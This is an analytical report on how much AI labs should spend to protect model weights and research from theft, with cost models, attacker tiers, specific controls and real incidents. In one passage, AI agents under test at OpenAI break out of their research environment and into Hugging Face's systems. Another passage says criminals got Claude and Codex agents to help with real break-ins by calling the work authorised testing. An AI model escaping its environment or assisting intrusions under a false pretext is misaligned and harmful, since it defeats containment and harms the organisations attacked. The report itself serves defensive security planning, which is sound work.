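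A lab can also deter attackers by raising the cost of each attempt. If an attempt on Lab A cost $100 million instead of $10 million, the attacker would give up once its chance of success fell below 9.5%. Lab A could lower the chance to that level by spending about $215 million. Ebel and Mitra treat the attacker's cost as fixed, while Willemson notes that security spending also raises this cost but leaves the question to later research. A control that forces an attacker to use up a rare zero-day or send someone in person may therefore be worth more than it would be if it only lowered the attacker's chance of success.

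*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats finding flaws and repairing them as separate investments. Across nearly 26,000 combinations of costs, the defender does best to deter the attack if either activity is cheap enough, and to spend nothing more if both are expensive. At costs in between, it should invest in one or both even though the attack remains profitable. In one such case the defender pays for both and the attacker still succeeds a third of the time, so a lab can spend sensibly on both activities without deterring attacks.

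Defences that rely on AI may also lose value as attackers adapt. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker who aims its own AI spending at whatever the defender has deployed. In the model, this lowers the return on each unit of the defender's AI spending, and the effect grows as the defender invests more. A lab that extrapolates from an early success with AI-based monitoring would then overestimate the benefit of its next purchase.

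### Several labs and one thief

A thief who wants a leading model may not care which lab it comes from. In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), a group's safety can depend on its members' total effort, on the greatest effort by any one member (the "best shot"), or on the least (the "weakest link"). Varian is concerned that each member has a reason to rely on the others, so the group does too little.

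Labs with similar models are close to the weakest-link case. Suppose a state can try to steal a model from any of three labs, with a 5% chance of success at two of them and 30% at the third. It will target the third, so its chance of getting a model stays at 30% even if one of the safer labs halves its risk. Society would gain far more if the money were spent at the weakest lab, but the safer labs have little reason to pay for a competitor's security.

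Labs may even benefit from a rival's weak security, because it can draw thieves away from them. Farrow and Szanton include this diversion of attacks in their extension of the Gordon-Loeb model. A lab that diverts a thief to a rival protects its own profits without preventing a theft, so it could spend too much from society's point of view while the weakest lab spends too little. The argument weakens if one lab is clearly ahead, because a thief who wants the best model then has only one target.

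Other protective work fits the other two cases better. If labs pool reports of attempted break-ins, protection grows with their total effort. If one lab develops a secure hardware design and shares it, all the labs can rely on that best effort, though each would prefer that another lab paid for it.

### Few models of AI theft

There appears to be no published formal model of how much an AI developer should spend to prevent the theft of its weights. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) comes closest, but it concerns firms that deploy AI. In its model, a firm should spend √(λθ) − 1 on defence for each unit of AI it uses, where θ is the AI's capability and λ is the size of the loss from a breach. If λθ is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing. The square root and cutoff are the same as in the case of the three labs, but here spending scales with how much AI the firm uses.

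Models of AI races mostly examine safety precautions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams choose between safe and unsafe development in each round and share the market according to their speed. *To regulate or not* (2019) gives teams a similar choice and adds a risk that an unsafe team suffers a disaster and loses its gains. Teams in these two models do not choose how well to guard their work.

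*Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses theft as a way for a leader to lose its advantage, and notes that a thief may erase much of a lead without taking the weights. But its payoff table covers only whether each side races, so a lab can't derive a security budget from it. Theft is much more prominent in role-playing exercises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players stole weights or algorithmic secrets in every game, often secretly, and that victims sometimes learned only near the end that they had lost their lead. These games show that people who imagine themselves in a race readily turn to theft, but not how often real states would try it or how much protection would stop them.

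### How well the assumptions fit an AI lab

A lab has almost no data with which to estimate v. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Car insurers, by contrast, can price accidents using data from millions of them. Gordon and Loeb list the lack of a simple way to estimate threats and vulnerabilities as one limitation of their work.

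Small errors in estimating vulnerability can change the best budget a lot. Suppose Lab B knew only that its vulnerability was between 20% and 40%, a range as wide as one step on RAND's scale. Its best budget would be zero at 20% and $828 million at 40%.

The loss also falls outside the scope of Gordon and Loeb's model, which they restricted to moderate losses and did not intend for national assets or potential catastrophes. The model assumes a risk-neutral firm, which treats a 30% chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $3 billion. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $10 billion has good reason to treat the two differently. Gordon and Loeb note that a risk-averse firm would spend more, by an amount that depends on how risk-averse it is.

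Another reason to spend more than the formula recommends is that a lab can partly reverse overspending, by selling some of the equipment and reassigning staff, but can't get stolen weights back. However, *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to several periods, and in that version an expected change in technology can lower the best level of spending. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes the assumption of a single isolated attack, so it suits a lab that expects a campaign by one determined state.

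Deterrence calculations are also less suited to states, because they assume an attacker who weighs financial costs against financial gains. A criminal gang has to find a buyer for the weights, so a lab can at least guess at its profit. A state may want the weights for military or strategic reasons and be willing to lose money on the operation. If it valued them at $100 billion instead of $1 billion, Lab A's price of deterrence would rise from $2.9 billion to about $300 billion. Ebel and Mitra suggest studying the defender's worst case to allow for irrational attackers, and warn that either side could spread false estimates of gains and losses to mislead the other. Threats of sanctions or retaliation could help deter states in ways that a lab can't, which may help explain why the experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national deterrence strategy as most important.

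Because the inputs are so uncertain, the formula is more useful when a lab or regulator starts with a proposed budget and calculates how large a loss would justify it. For Lab C, with a 30% vulnerability and a cost of $4 billion to halve its risk, spending is justified only if the loss would exceed $13 billion. A budget of $1 billion is right for a loss of about $21 billion, and one of $7 billion for a loss of about $100 billion. People who can't estimate the harm from stolen weights may still be able to agree on whether it would exceed $21 billion.

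## Controls that stop criminals, opportunists and ordinary insiders

A lab that plans for attackers up to OC3 can usually buy protection in small steps, and the Gordon-Loeb model fits that situation best. The controls are those any large company needs: logins that are hard to steal, narrow access, prompt software patches, managed devices, useful logs, reviews of internal tools, and checks on suppliers and staff. Broad internal access worsened at least two of four incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2023 and 2026, and intruders got in through outside software in two. None of the four is known to have involved theft of weights. A lab that already has strong logins therefore probably gains most from narrowing access and controlling outside software.

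Four incidents can't show how much a control lowers risk in general. A login provider could estimate this by comparing break-ins on accounts with and without a hardware key, and an insurer could compare claims from customers with different controls. But a company that issues hardware keys may also be more careful in other ways, such as patching faster, so the keys may not account for the whole difference. Insurance claims also leave out attacks that victims don't notice, such as the quiet copying of research. And if most of the attacks in the data are crude ones aimed at thousands of targets, even a control's very high success rate is weak evidence that it would stop a patient intruder targeting one lab.

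### Logins and devices

Phishing lures someone to a fake login page. A second check, such as a code sent by text message, stops a thief who has only the password, but it fails if the fake page also collects the code and passes it to the real site within seconds. A hardware key responds only to the genuine site's address, so the fake page gets nothing it can reuse. This makes the login "phishing-resistant", and RAND asks for such keys from SL2 upwards.

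Training staff to spot fake pages is a poor substitute for hardware keys at a large company. Suppose an attacker sends a convincing message to 1,000 employees, and each has an independent 1% chance of falling for it. The chance that at least one of them gives away a password is above 99.9%. If training halves each person's chance, the attacker still has a 99.3% chance of getting a password. With hardware keys, the attacker can still get the password but can't log in with it.

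Hardware keys also make leaked passwords much less useful. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their research environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the agents had combined previously unknown flaws with account credentials leaked online.

A thief can get round even a hardware key by stealing a session token, which a site gives the browser after login so that the employee doesn't have to log in again for every page. Anyone who copies the token can act as that employee until it expires. Malicious software on a laptop can collect both tokens and stored passwords. With device management, the company decides which programs may run on staff machines, keeps those machines up to date and refuses work logins from any others.

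An unsigned news item, *openai caught in tanstack npm supply chain chaos* (2026), describes this kind of theft. Hackers infected two OpenAI employees' devices and took login details for npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, as part of a wider campaign against npm users. OpenAI said the hackers reached no customer data, production systems or released software, but it still had to replace the certificates that identify several desktop programs as its own. Tighter rules on installing outside code might have kept the hackers off the devices, though such rules would have inconvenienced developers.

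### Outside software and suppliers

Patching closes flaws that attackers can look up. It is harder than it sounds because a company has to patch both its software and the components inside it, even on systems that nobody considers sensitive.

In July 2026, researchers at the security startup Hacktron exploited one such system under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* describes the attack. The researchers uploaded a malicious profile picture to OpenAI's community forum, which runs on a third-party product called Discourse. The forum processed the picture with an outdated image library, and a memory error in that library let them run their own code on the server. There they took session tokens and used a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets one login open many services, to impersonate an employee.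 The employee's account was connected to OpenAI's private code, and the researchers submitted a harmless change as proof.

An up-to-date image library would have stopped this attack, as would a forum with no route to staff accounts. Narrower access for the employee would have limited the damage. Hardware keys would have done little because the researchers bypassed the login page.

Hacktron told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that three of its researchers carried out the break-in. That puts the operation somewhere between OC2 and OC3. But the researchers had an authorised version of Anthropic's Claude with fewer restrictions on hacking, so a criminal group of the same size might have found the work harder. Hacktron says it stopped as soon as it had access and did not study or download the code. OpenAI said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks, and told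 Reuters that the main code repository does not contain model weights.

In early October 2026, a startup called Cathedral Systems told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems, also under a bug bounty programme. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for several days and failed, then deployed AI agents that took less than 12 hours to find a way in through third-party business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data and Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report.

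Both companies agree that Cathedral got in, but they disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic says Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no source code or weights. It also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Cathedral and Hacktron sell security work and gain from publicity about a successful break-in. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to play the incident down.

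Cathedral is a well-funded company, but its operation took only a few days of human effort and half a day of work by AI agents, which fits easily within the limits of OC3 and perhaps OC2. The useful control here was checking suppliers. Before connecting an outside product to its own systems, a lab can ask how the supplier finds and repairs flaws, limit what data the product can read, and make sure it can disconnect the product quickly. Anthropic disconnected the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed repairs. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI startup Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he called outside connections an acute problem for the whole industry.

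Checking every supplier thoroughly would be expensive, so a lab can start by looking at what each product can access. A flaw in a scheduling tool matters little if the tool can read only calendars. If the tool can also read Slack, the lab should protect it about as carefully as Slack itself.

### Access inside the company

Least-privilege access means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. This limits what intruders can get from one stolen account, though it doesn't keep them out, and it applies equally to an employee who turns against the company.

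In 2023, an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said that the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, but anyone who takes over any employee's account can read those channels. The published accounts don't establish how skilled the intruder was. If one stolen login was enough, a single professional at OC2 could have done it. Restricting technical discussions to channels for the people working on them would have reduced the loss, whatever the intruder's tier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for roughly this at ISL2, their second level of protection for algorithmic insights.

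Similar concerns persisted at OpenAI after the intrusion. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects they didn't work on. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that it has restricted access to sensitive research. The five people spoke anonymously and some of what they described is in the past, so the current state of OpenAI's access controls is unclear.

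AI search tools create a related problem inside a company. An employee may have permission to open thousands of documents but would never find most of them without a good AI assistant. Before introducing one, a lab has to correct old permissions or give the assistant narrower access than the employee has.

Internal tools also need security reviews, because staff build and change them quickly and often treat them as temporary. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed such tools, including the sandboxes (closed-off environments) where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified the tools without testing the changes for security. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly. Such reviews can find a forgotten password in a script or a test system with a route to the internet, either of which an intruder could use to get from a minor machine to an important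 one.

### Employees who turn against the company

People can obtain some sensitive information without opening a protected file. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder around September 30, 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that it had been there for about two days. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to learn about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The charge does not establish his guilt.

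An employee acting alone would belong to OC3. The case may be more serious, because the filing also describes regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) also reports an allegation that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the United States. If a government directed the recording, the operation would fit OC4 better.

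Login controls and patches would not have prevented this. A lock that admits only people invited to a meeting might have prevented it, and regular searches of sensitive rooms would limit how long a device can record. Narrower access to travel plans would have made it harder to work out which officials to target. The duty to report foreign contacts in the draft SL5 standard might have given an earlier warning, but only if the employee had reported them honestly.

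Hiring checks address a narrower set of risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the company warned investors about people who might seek jobs under false identities to reach its data and outsiders who might pressure its employees. A background check can expose a false identity but can't predict pressure or a job offer two years later, so a lab also needs later checks and a way for employees to report an approach without fear of losing their jobs.

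A case at Google shows how much an insider can take if nobody examines the logs in time. According to prosecutors in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, the engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year. He allegedly copied material into a notes application and converted it to PDFs before uploading it, to avoid detection. When Google confronted him about some uploads in December 2023, he said he had no intention of leaving. According to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*, he had not told Google about his roles at two Chinese companies, and a colleague scanned his badge so that he appeared to be in the office while he was in China. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026.

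Google had records of both the uploads and the badge scans. Responding faster to unusual copying and comparing the two sets of records would have helped, since someone uploading from abroad can't also be entering a building in California. If Ding had uploaded the files at a steady rate, detection after one month would have limited the loss to about 42 files instead of 500. Early detection protects algorithmic insights less well, because one document may contain most of the value, and even an egress limit wouldn't stop a file that small.

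### Cheaper ways to find flaws

AI systems have made finding and exploiting flaws much cheaper for both attackers and defenders. According to VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*, Mohan Pedhapati, Hacktron's technology chief, reported spending about $2,283 and 20 hours over roughly a week guiding Claude Opus to build a working attack on an outdated version of the browser software inside Discord, a chat application. The $2,283 is less than a quarter of the $10,000 budget for an OC2 operation, although the target was out of date and the researcher was an expert.

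Criminals have access to similar help. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that investigators recovered logs of more than 1,000 AI agent sessions from a server used in real break-ins. The intruder had told the agents that the work was authorised security testing. The tools have also improved quickly. Hacktron's researchers failed to build their attack on OpenAI's forum with Claude Opus 4.8 but succeeded with Opus 5.

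Cheaper attacks are harder to deter because, in Ebel and Mitra's model, attackers accept a lower chance of success when an attempt costs less. If the prize is worth $1 million and AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $10,000 to $2,000, the lab has to lower the attacker's chance of success from about 1% to about 0.2% to get the same deterrence.

Defenders have some advantages in using the same tools, since they can read their own code and search their systems without hiding. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses AI models to check code changes and to look for excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems. AI also triages almost all security alerts, while people make the high-impact decisions. Brockman said an AI agent found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes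 and spent another hour dealing with them. A personal website has few users and little old code, so repairs at a company will usually take far longer.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced another round of internal testing and hired the two startups that had broken into leading labs. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's teams and use its models to look for flaws. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's chief executive, Zayne Zhang, said his company would prioritize connections with third-party services. Those connections are a sensible place to start because both break-ins used outside software.

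OpenAI also raised its bug bounties. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The base reward for a critical flaw in a core product can now reach $30,000. Exceptional finds can still earn a base reward of $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses. In one of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with a single click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. Hacktron received $6,500 for its whole attack.

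Bounties are cheap in that the lab pays only for flaws that outsiders find. Even the new maximum is small beside the hypothetical security budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars in the earlier examples. But a dishonest researcher might get more by selling a serious flaw than by reporting it, and higher rewards narrow that gap without necessarily closing it. Bounties also bring strangers into contact with real systems, as the dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral shows, so a lab needs clear rules about how far researchers may go and what they must disclose afterwards.

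Finding more flaws helps only if someone repairs them. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) points out that a company still has to establish whether an attacker can exploit a weakness, then develop and deploy a fix. This work limits how much a lab can save by improving discovery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab spends $4,000 to find each flaw and $6,000 to confirm and fix it, so an annual budget of $1 million covers 100 flaws.

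| Situation | Cost per repaired flaw | Flaws repaired for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10,000 | 100 |
| AI makes finding flaws ten times cheaper | $6,400 | 156 |
| The same, with nine false alarms per real flaw at $200 each | $8,200 | 122 |

A tenfold fall in the cost of finding flaws thus raises the number of repairs by only 56%, and false alarms cancel more than half of that gain. Curl, a widely used open-source project, ended its bounty programme in January 2026 because it was receiving many unreliable reports, some of them generated with AI. OpenAI now pays a 15% bonus for reports with a proof that its engineers can reproduce, which should reduce the time they spend on false alarms. A lab that buys AI tools for finding flaws should therefore budget for more engineers to repair them, or its list of known, unrepaired flaws will grow.

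### What these controls add against states

States use easy methods when they are available. In 2025, Anthropic reported that state-sponsored Chinese hackers had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) reports that the hackers collected user names and passwords, then used the valid ones to steal private data. Only a small number of the attacks reportedly succeeded. Hardware keys and narrow access work against this method whoever uses it, because a stolen password gives a state no more access than it gives a criminal.

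Closing these routes forces a state to use more expensive methods, such as a zero-day or a recruited employee. This matters most when the state has many possible targets and no special interest in one lab. Good basic security also leaves fewer routine break-ins to investigate, so the security team has more time to notice a careful intruder.

A state that has singled out one lab will usually make the extra effort needed to get past these controls. Nearly all the attack vectors on RAND's list are feasible for OC4 attackers, and many don't depend on a weak password or an outdated software library. In the earlier example with four open routes, the first two controls removed most of the risk from OC3 attackers but little from OC4, because a state could still get in through a compromised software library or a device planted in the data centre.

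## Controls that limit theft after a break-in

A lab can make weights hard to steal even after an intruder gets in. This kind of defence suits weights because the file is huge, few people need to copy it, and the lab uses it on known machines. An intruder who reaches the right server, by whatever route, still has to make a long and conspicuous transfer.

### Fewer copies and fewer sites

Reducing the number of copies comes first, because the other controls protect only the copies a lab knows about. Suppose a lab keeps the weights at 20 sites, each with an independent 2% chance a year of a break-in that ends in theft. (These numbers, like those in the examples below, are invented.) The lab then has a 33% chance of at least one theft each year. With four sites, the chance is 8%.

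At SL2, RAND allows researchers to copy the weights to other company servers, as long as the lab blocks copies that break its rules or searches for them regularly. At SL3, employees can't make extra copies. The lab keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that it doesn't share with other organisations or use for less secure work. Anyone who needs a full copy, for instance to set up a new data centre, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive.

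The main drawback of keeping the weights at fewer sites is inconvenience. Researchers have to run their experiments where the weights are, customers far from the remaining sites may get slower answers, and the service has fewer backup sites if one fails. But every attacker tier loses some easy targets. States lose the most, since RAND scored them well above criminal gangs at stealing a less secure copy. A state that would have attacked the weakest of 20 sites can still concentrate on the weakest of four, though, so the lab should spend some of its savings on guarding the four that remain.

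### Interfaces that hide the weights

A narrow interface lets people use a model without reading its weights. For customers, it can accept and return text. For researchers tuning a model, RAND suggests one function that runs data forwards through the model and another that sends error signals back through it. The security team has to check that nobody can reconstruct the weights by calling these functions many times.

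RAND would let researchers who need more freedom run any code they like next to the weights, but limit how much data they can take out. In one example, each approved researcher gets 1 GB of output a month, and no more than 50 accounts get this quota. One researcher could then take out about 1.2% of a 1 TB model in a year. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts could take out the whole model in 20 months, so the number of accounts matters as much as the size of each quota. For the most flexible work, RAND suggests a room with an isolated network, where engineers can handle the weights freely but can't bring in or remove any electronic device.

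Much of the cost comes from rebuilding tools. Popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, often reads the weights directly, so it would have to change or move to the isolated room. RAND's SL3 benchmark also limits access to 100 people for running their own code under an output limit, 50 for the isolated network and 20 for making copies. Some of RAND's experts said weights can't be secure unless the total number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

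A well-reviewed software interface should stop most OC3 attackers, but a state may know of a flaw that the lab doesn't. At SL4, RAND therefore recommends simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code. Even with a perfect interface, a rival can use a model's answers to train an imitation.

### Two-person approval

Two-person approval prevents anyone from accessing the weights alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company automated this. To get access, an employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

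This is probably the cheapest control in this group. If a lab handles 200 requests a week and each takes ten minutes of staff time, the work takes about 33 hours a week, or roughly one full-time job. Delays while people wait may cost the lab more than the staff time, especially when something breaks at night.

Requiring a second person's approval works well against a single disloyal employee or stolen account. If an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over any given account, the chance of taking over two particular accounts is 1%, provided the two takeovers are independent. Often they aren't, because the same malicious software may infect both laptops or the second person may approve every request without reading it. An OC4 operation also has the time to recruit or deceive two people.

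Computers load the weights all day to serve customers, and no one approves each load, so the approval rule has to cover changes to the code those computers run. RAND calls for at least two people to approve such changes at SL3, with no emergency override. At SL4, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours. Without the delay, a thief with access to several employees' devices could propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

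### Egress limits

Egress limits, which restrict outgoing data, make large models slow to steal. A model with one trillion weights takes up 1 TB if each weight needs one byte. If a thief can send out 1 MB per second unnoticed, copying the file takes about 12 days. At 10 kB per second, it takes about three years.

The limit only delays the theft, so its value depends on how well the lab detects intruders. If the lab has a 1% chance of finding the thief on any given day, it has an 11% chance of stopping the 12-day transfer and is almost certain to stop the three-year one. Against a state that hides well enough to cut the daily chance to 0.1%, those figures fall to 1% and 69%. The model may also be outdated by the time a slow transfer finishes, for example if the transfer takes three years and the lab replaces its best model every year.

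A thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only four bits, or half a byte, per parameter. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file. The last column of the table uses RAND's example cap for SL4, which limits total outflow per year to 5% of the size of the weights.

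| What the thief needs | At 1 MB per second | At 10 kB per second | At RAND's SL4 cap (about 1.6 kB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file (1 TB) | 12 days | 3.2 years | 20 years |
| Four bits per parameter (500 GB) | 6 days | 1.6 years | 10 years |
| A quarter of that (125 GB) | 35 hours | 4.8 months | 2.5 years |
| A tenth of the file (100 GB) | 28 hours | 3.8 months | 2 years |

RAND warns that the whole approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

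A large public service weakens the limit further because it has to send out a lot of data. Suppose a service produces a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each. Its answers would total 4 MB per second and add up to the size of the weights every three days. RAND's cap would allow only about 400 tokens per second, enough for 20 customers at 20 tokens per second each.

The lab could instead limit each group of machines separately. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe groups of chips (for example, 128 per group) with fast connections to one another and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry a model's answers but not the much larger data flows needed to train a model across many groups. They want to detect or prevent forbidden training runs, and they think the design needs only minor changes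 to existing technology.

The same design would stop an intruder in one group from using the whole service's bandwidth. If each group sends out 4,000 tokens (16 kB) per second, a thief who took over a group's entire connection would need two years to copy the full file, or ten weeks to copy 100 GB. Customers would also notice that their answers had stopped.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them an extremely useful way to prevent theft with little harm to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views could be right for different systems, since a tight limit is practical for a research cluster that sends out little data but not for a system that serves millions of customers.

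Anthropic had put "preliminary" egress limits in place by May 2025, and its systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. The company described this control as more experimental than the others in a set of more than 100 new ones, and it didn't publish the limits. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet.

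To set egress limits, Anthropic's staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which also helped them detect and respond to intrusions. The company also saw the limits as preparation for moving weights to isolated networks if that became necessary. *Activating ASL3 protections*, a shorter Anthropic announcement, listed egress limits and defences against more sophisticated insiders as areas for improvement. The company was also still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls. Exceptions to egress limits are especially dangerous because one unrestricted connection for backups could make every other limit useless.

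An egress limit can slow network theft by attackers of any tier, as long as they can't switch it off. Intruders who have taken over the servers may be able to change a limit set in software, so RAND wants hardware to enforce it at SL4, for instance through cables with limited bandwidth.

### Checking a model's answers for stolen data

An intruder who controls the servers may disguise stolen data as ordinary traffic, including the model's own answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes detecting this by checking whether an answer came from the right model running correctly. A trusted machine can, for example, run the same question again and compare the results. Honest runs can differ slightly from one machine to another, so an intruder could still hide some data in the answers. The paper treats the theft as a game between attacker and defender and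 calculates an upper limit on how much data can leak.

Such checks could greatly strengthen an egress limit on a busy service. If 1% of the 4 MB per second in the earlier example could carry hidden data, a thief would need 29 days to take out 100 GB. If checks reduced that share a hundredfold, the theft would take almost eight years. Rerunning 1% of the answers would add roughly 1% to the cost of computing them. But the trusted machine needs its own copy of the weights, which the lab has to protect, and the checks are useless if the intruder controls that machine too.

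Constant monitoring also makes false alarms likely. If a daily test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 97%. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), a paper from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars research programme, uses anytime-valid tests, which keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level however often someone looks at the results. A lab can therefore act as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without waiting for a sample of fixed size.

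### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them before it can use them. Anyone who controls the computer's software may then be able to read the weights from memory. With confidential computing, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, so a rogue administrator or an employee of the cloud provider would see only encrypted data.

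Confidential computing protects weights only if the lab sets it up correctly. RAND wants the chip to create the encryption key inside the protected area and never release it. The area should run only code that the lab has audited and signed in advance, and that code should output nothing except the model's answers. These restrictions slow routine work, because engineers can't simply log in to fix a problem and every change needs another audit. The lab also needs chips that support confidential computing.

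Confidential computing should be strong against OC3 attackers and states that attack remotely, unless they find a flaw in the chip or the approved code. It is weaker against someone who can tamper with the hardware. In 2024, RAND noted that the versions available on AI chips lacked protection against physical attacks, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand well-resourced states. They describe one possible remedy, an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Until labs have hardware like this, they still need physical security.

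### Returns across several attacker tiers

The main argument for spending on these controls is that a thief who gets in by any route still has to get the weights out. The controls can therefore work even when the thief gets in by a route the lab hasn't thought of.

To see how much this could be worth, suppose the lab with four open routes in the earlier example can also buy an egress limit for $5 million a year. The limit stops nine in ten thefts through a bribed employee or a compromised software library, but it doesn't stop theft through a device planted in the data centre or from copies stored elsewhere. As before, a theft would cost the lab $100 million, and the attacker takes the best route still open.

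| Controls in place | Total yearly cost | Theft chance, OC3 | Theft chance, OC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured copies | $2 million | 15% | 55% |
| Secured copies and egress limit | $7 million | 1.5% | 45% |
| Secured copies, two-person access and inspected code | $12 million | 1% | 45% |
| Secured copies, egress limit and guarded hardware | $15 million | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| All four original controls, without an egress limit | $20 million | 0% | 0% |

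The egress limit does almost as much as two-person access and code inspection together, for half the price. It is excellent value against OC3 but achieves little against OC4 until the lab also guards its hardware. Even then, the expected loss from the remaining 5.5% chance of theft is slightly more than the $5 million the lab saves compared with the full set of original controls. That comparison favors the original controls because it assumes that each closes its route completely. Real controls don't, so a second barrier behind them is more valuable.

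Expert opinion supports only part of the claim that these controls give the best return. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, but they differed widely on which controls contribute most to security. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing higher for importance than for cost-effectiveness. The claim is most convincing for cheap measures that help against several tiers of attacker, such as removing stray copies, requiring a second person's approval and limiting traffic from research systems. It is weaker for secure hardware, which costs more and matters most against states.

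RAND's SL4 benchmark includes software that sits inside the protected system and constantly tries to send data out, and a team that tries to do the same by hand. If a lab records how much data gets out before anyone notices, it can replace the invented outflow rates above with measured ones.

### Why algorithmic insights benefit less

These controls protect algorithmic insights poorly because insights are small and many people need them. A 50 kB research note would get through a limit of 10 kB per second in five seconds. RAND gives the example of a research server limited to releasing 400 kB an hour, and the note would still get out in under eight minutes. A limit tight enough to stop the note would also stop most ordinary work.

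The other controls have similar problems. A lab can't confine an idea to four servers or require a second person to approve every conversation about an experiment. Confidential computing can hide code while it runs, but the people who wrote the code already know it.

Protecting a model's weights helps a little to keep the methods behind it secret, because a thief can learn some of those methods by studying the weights. A lab has to rely on compartmentalisation to protect the rest.

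## Defending against the most capable states: cost and diminishing returns

Approval requirements and limits on copies and outgoing data work only if a lab can trust the machines that enforce them and most of the people who run them. Operations at OC4 and OC5 can compromise both the machines and the people. Defending against these operations costs far more than defending against criminals, and experts disagree about how much protection the extra spending provides.

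### What states can do that gangs usually can't

States can collect software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND counted almost 30,000 flaws with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10 that were publicly reported over a decade. OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their connections, had 21 high-severity flaws in nine years. Skilled attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them, so a lab should expect a state to have several ready. A state can also spread the cost of its tools over many targets. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. If a tool costs $50 million to develop and a state uses it 50 times, the development cost is $1 million per operation.

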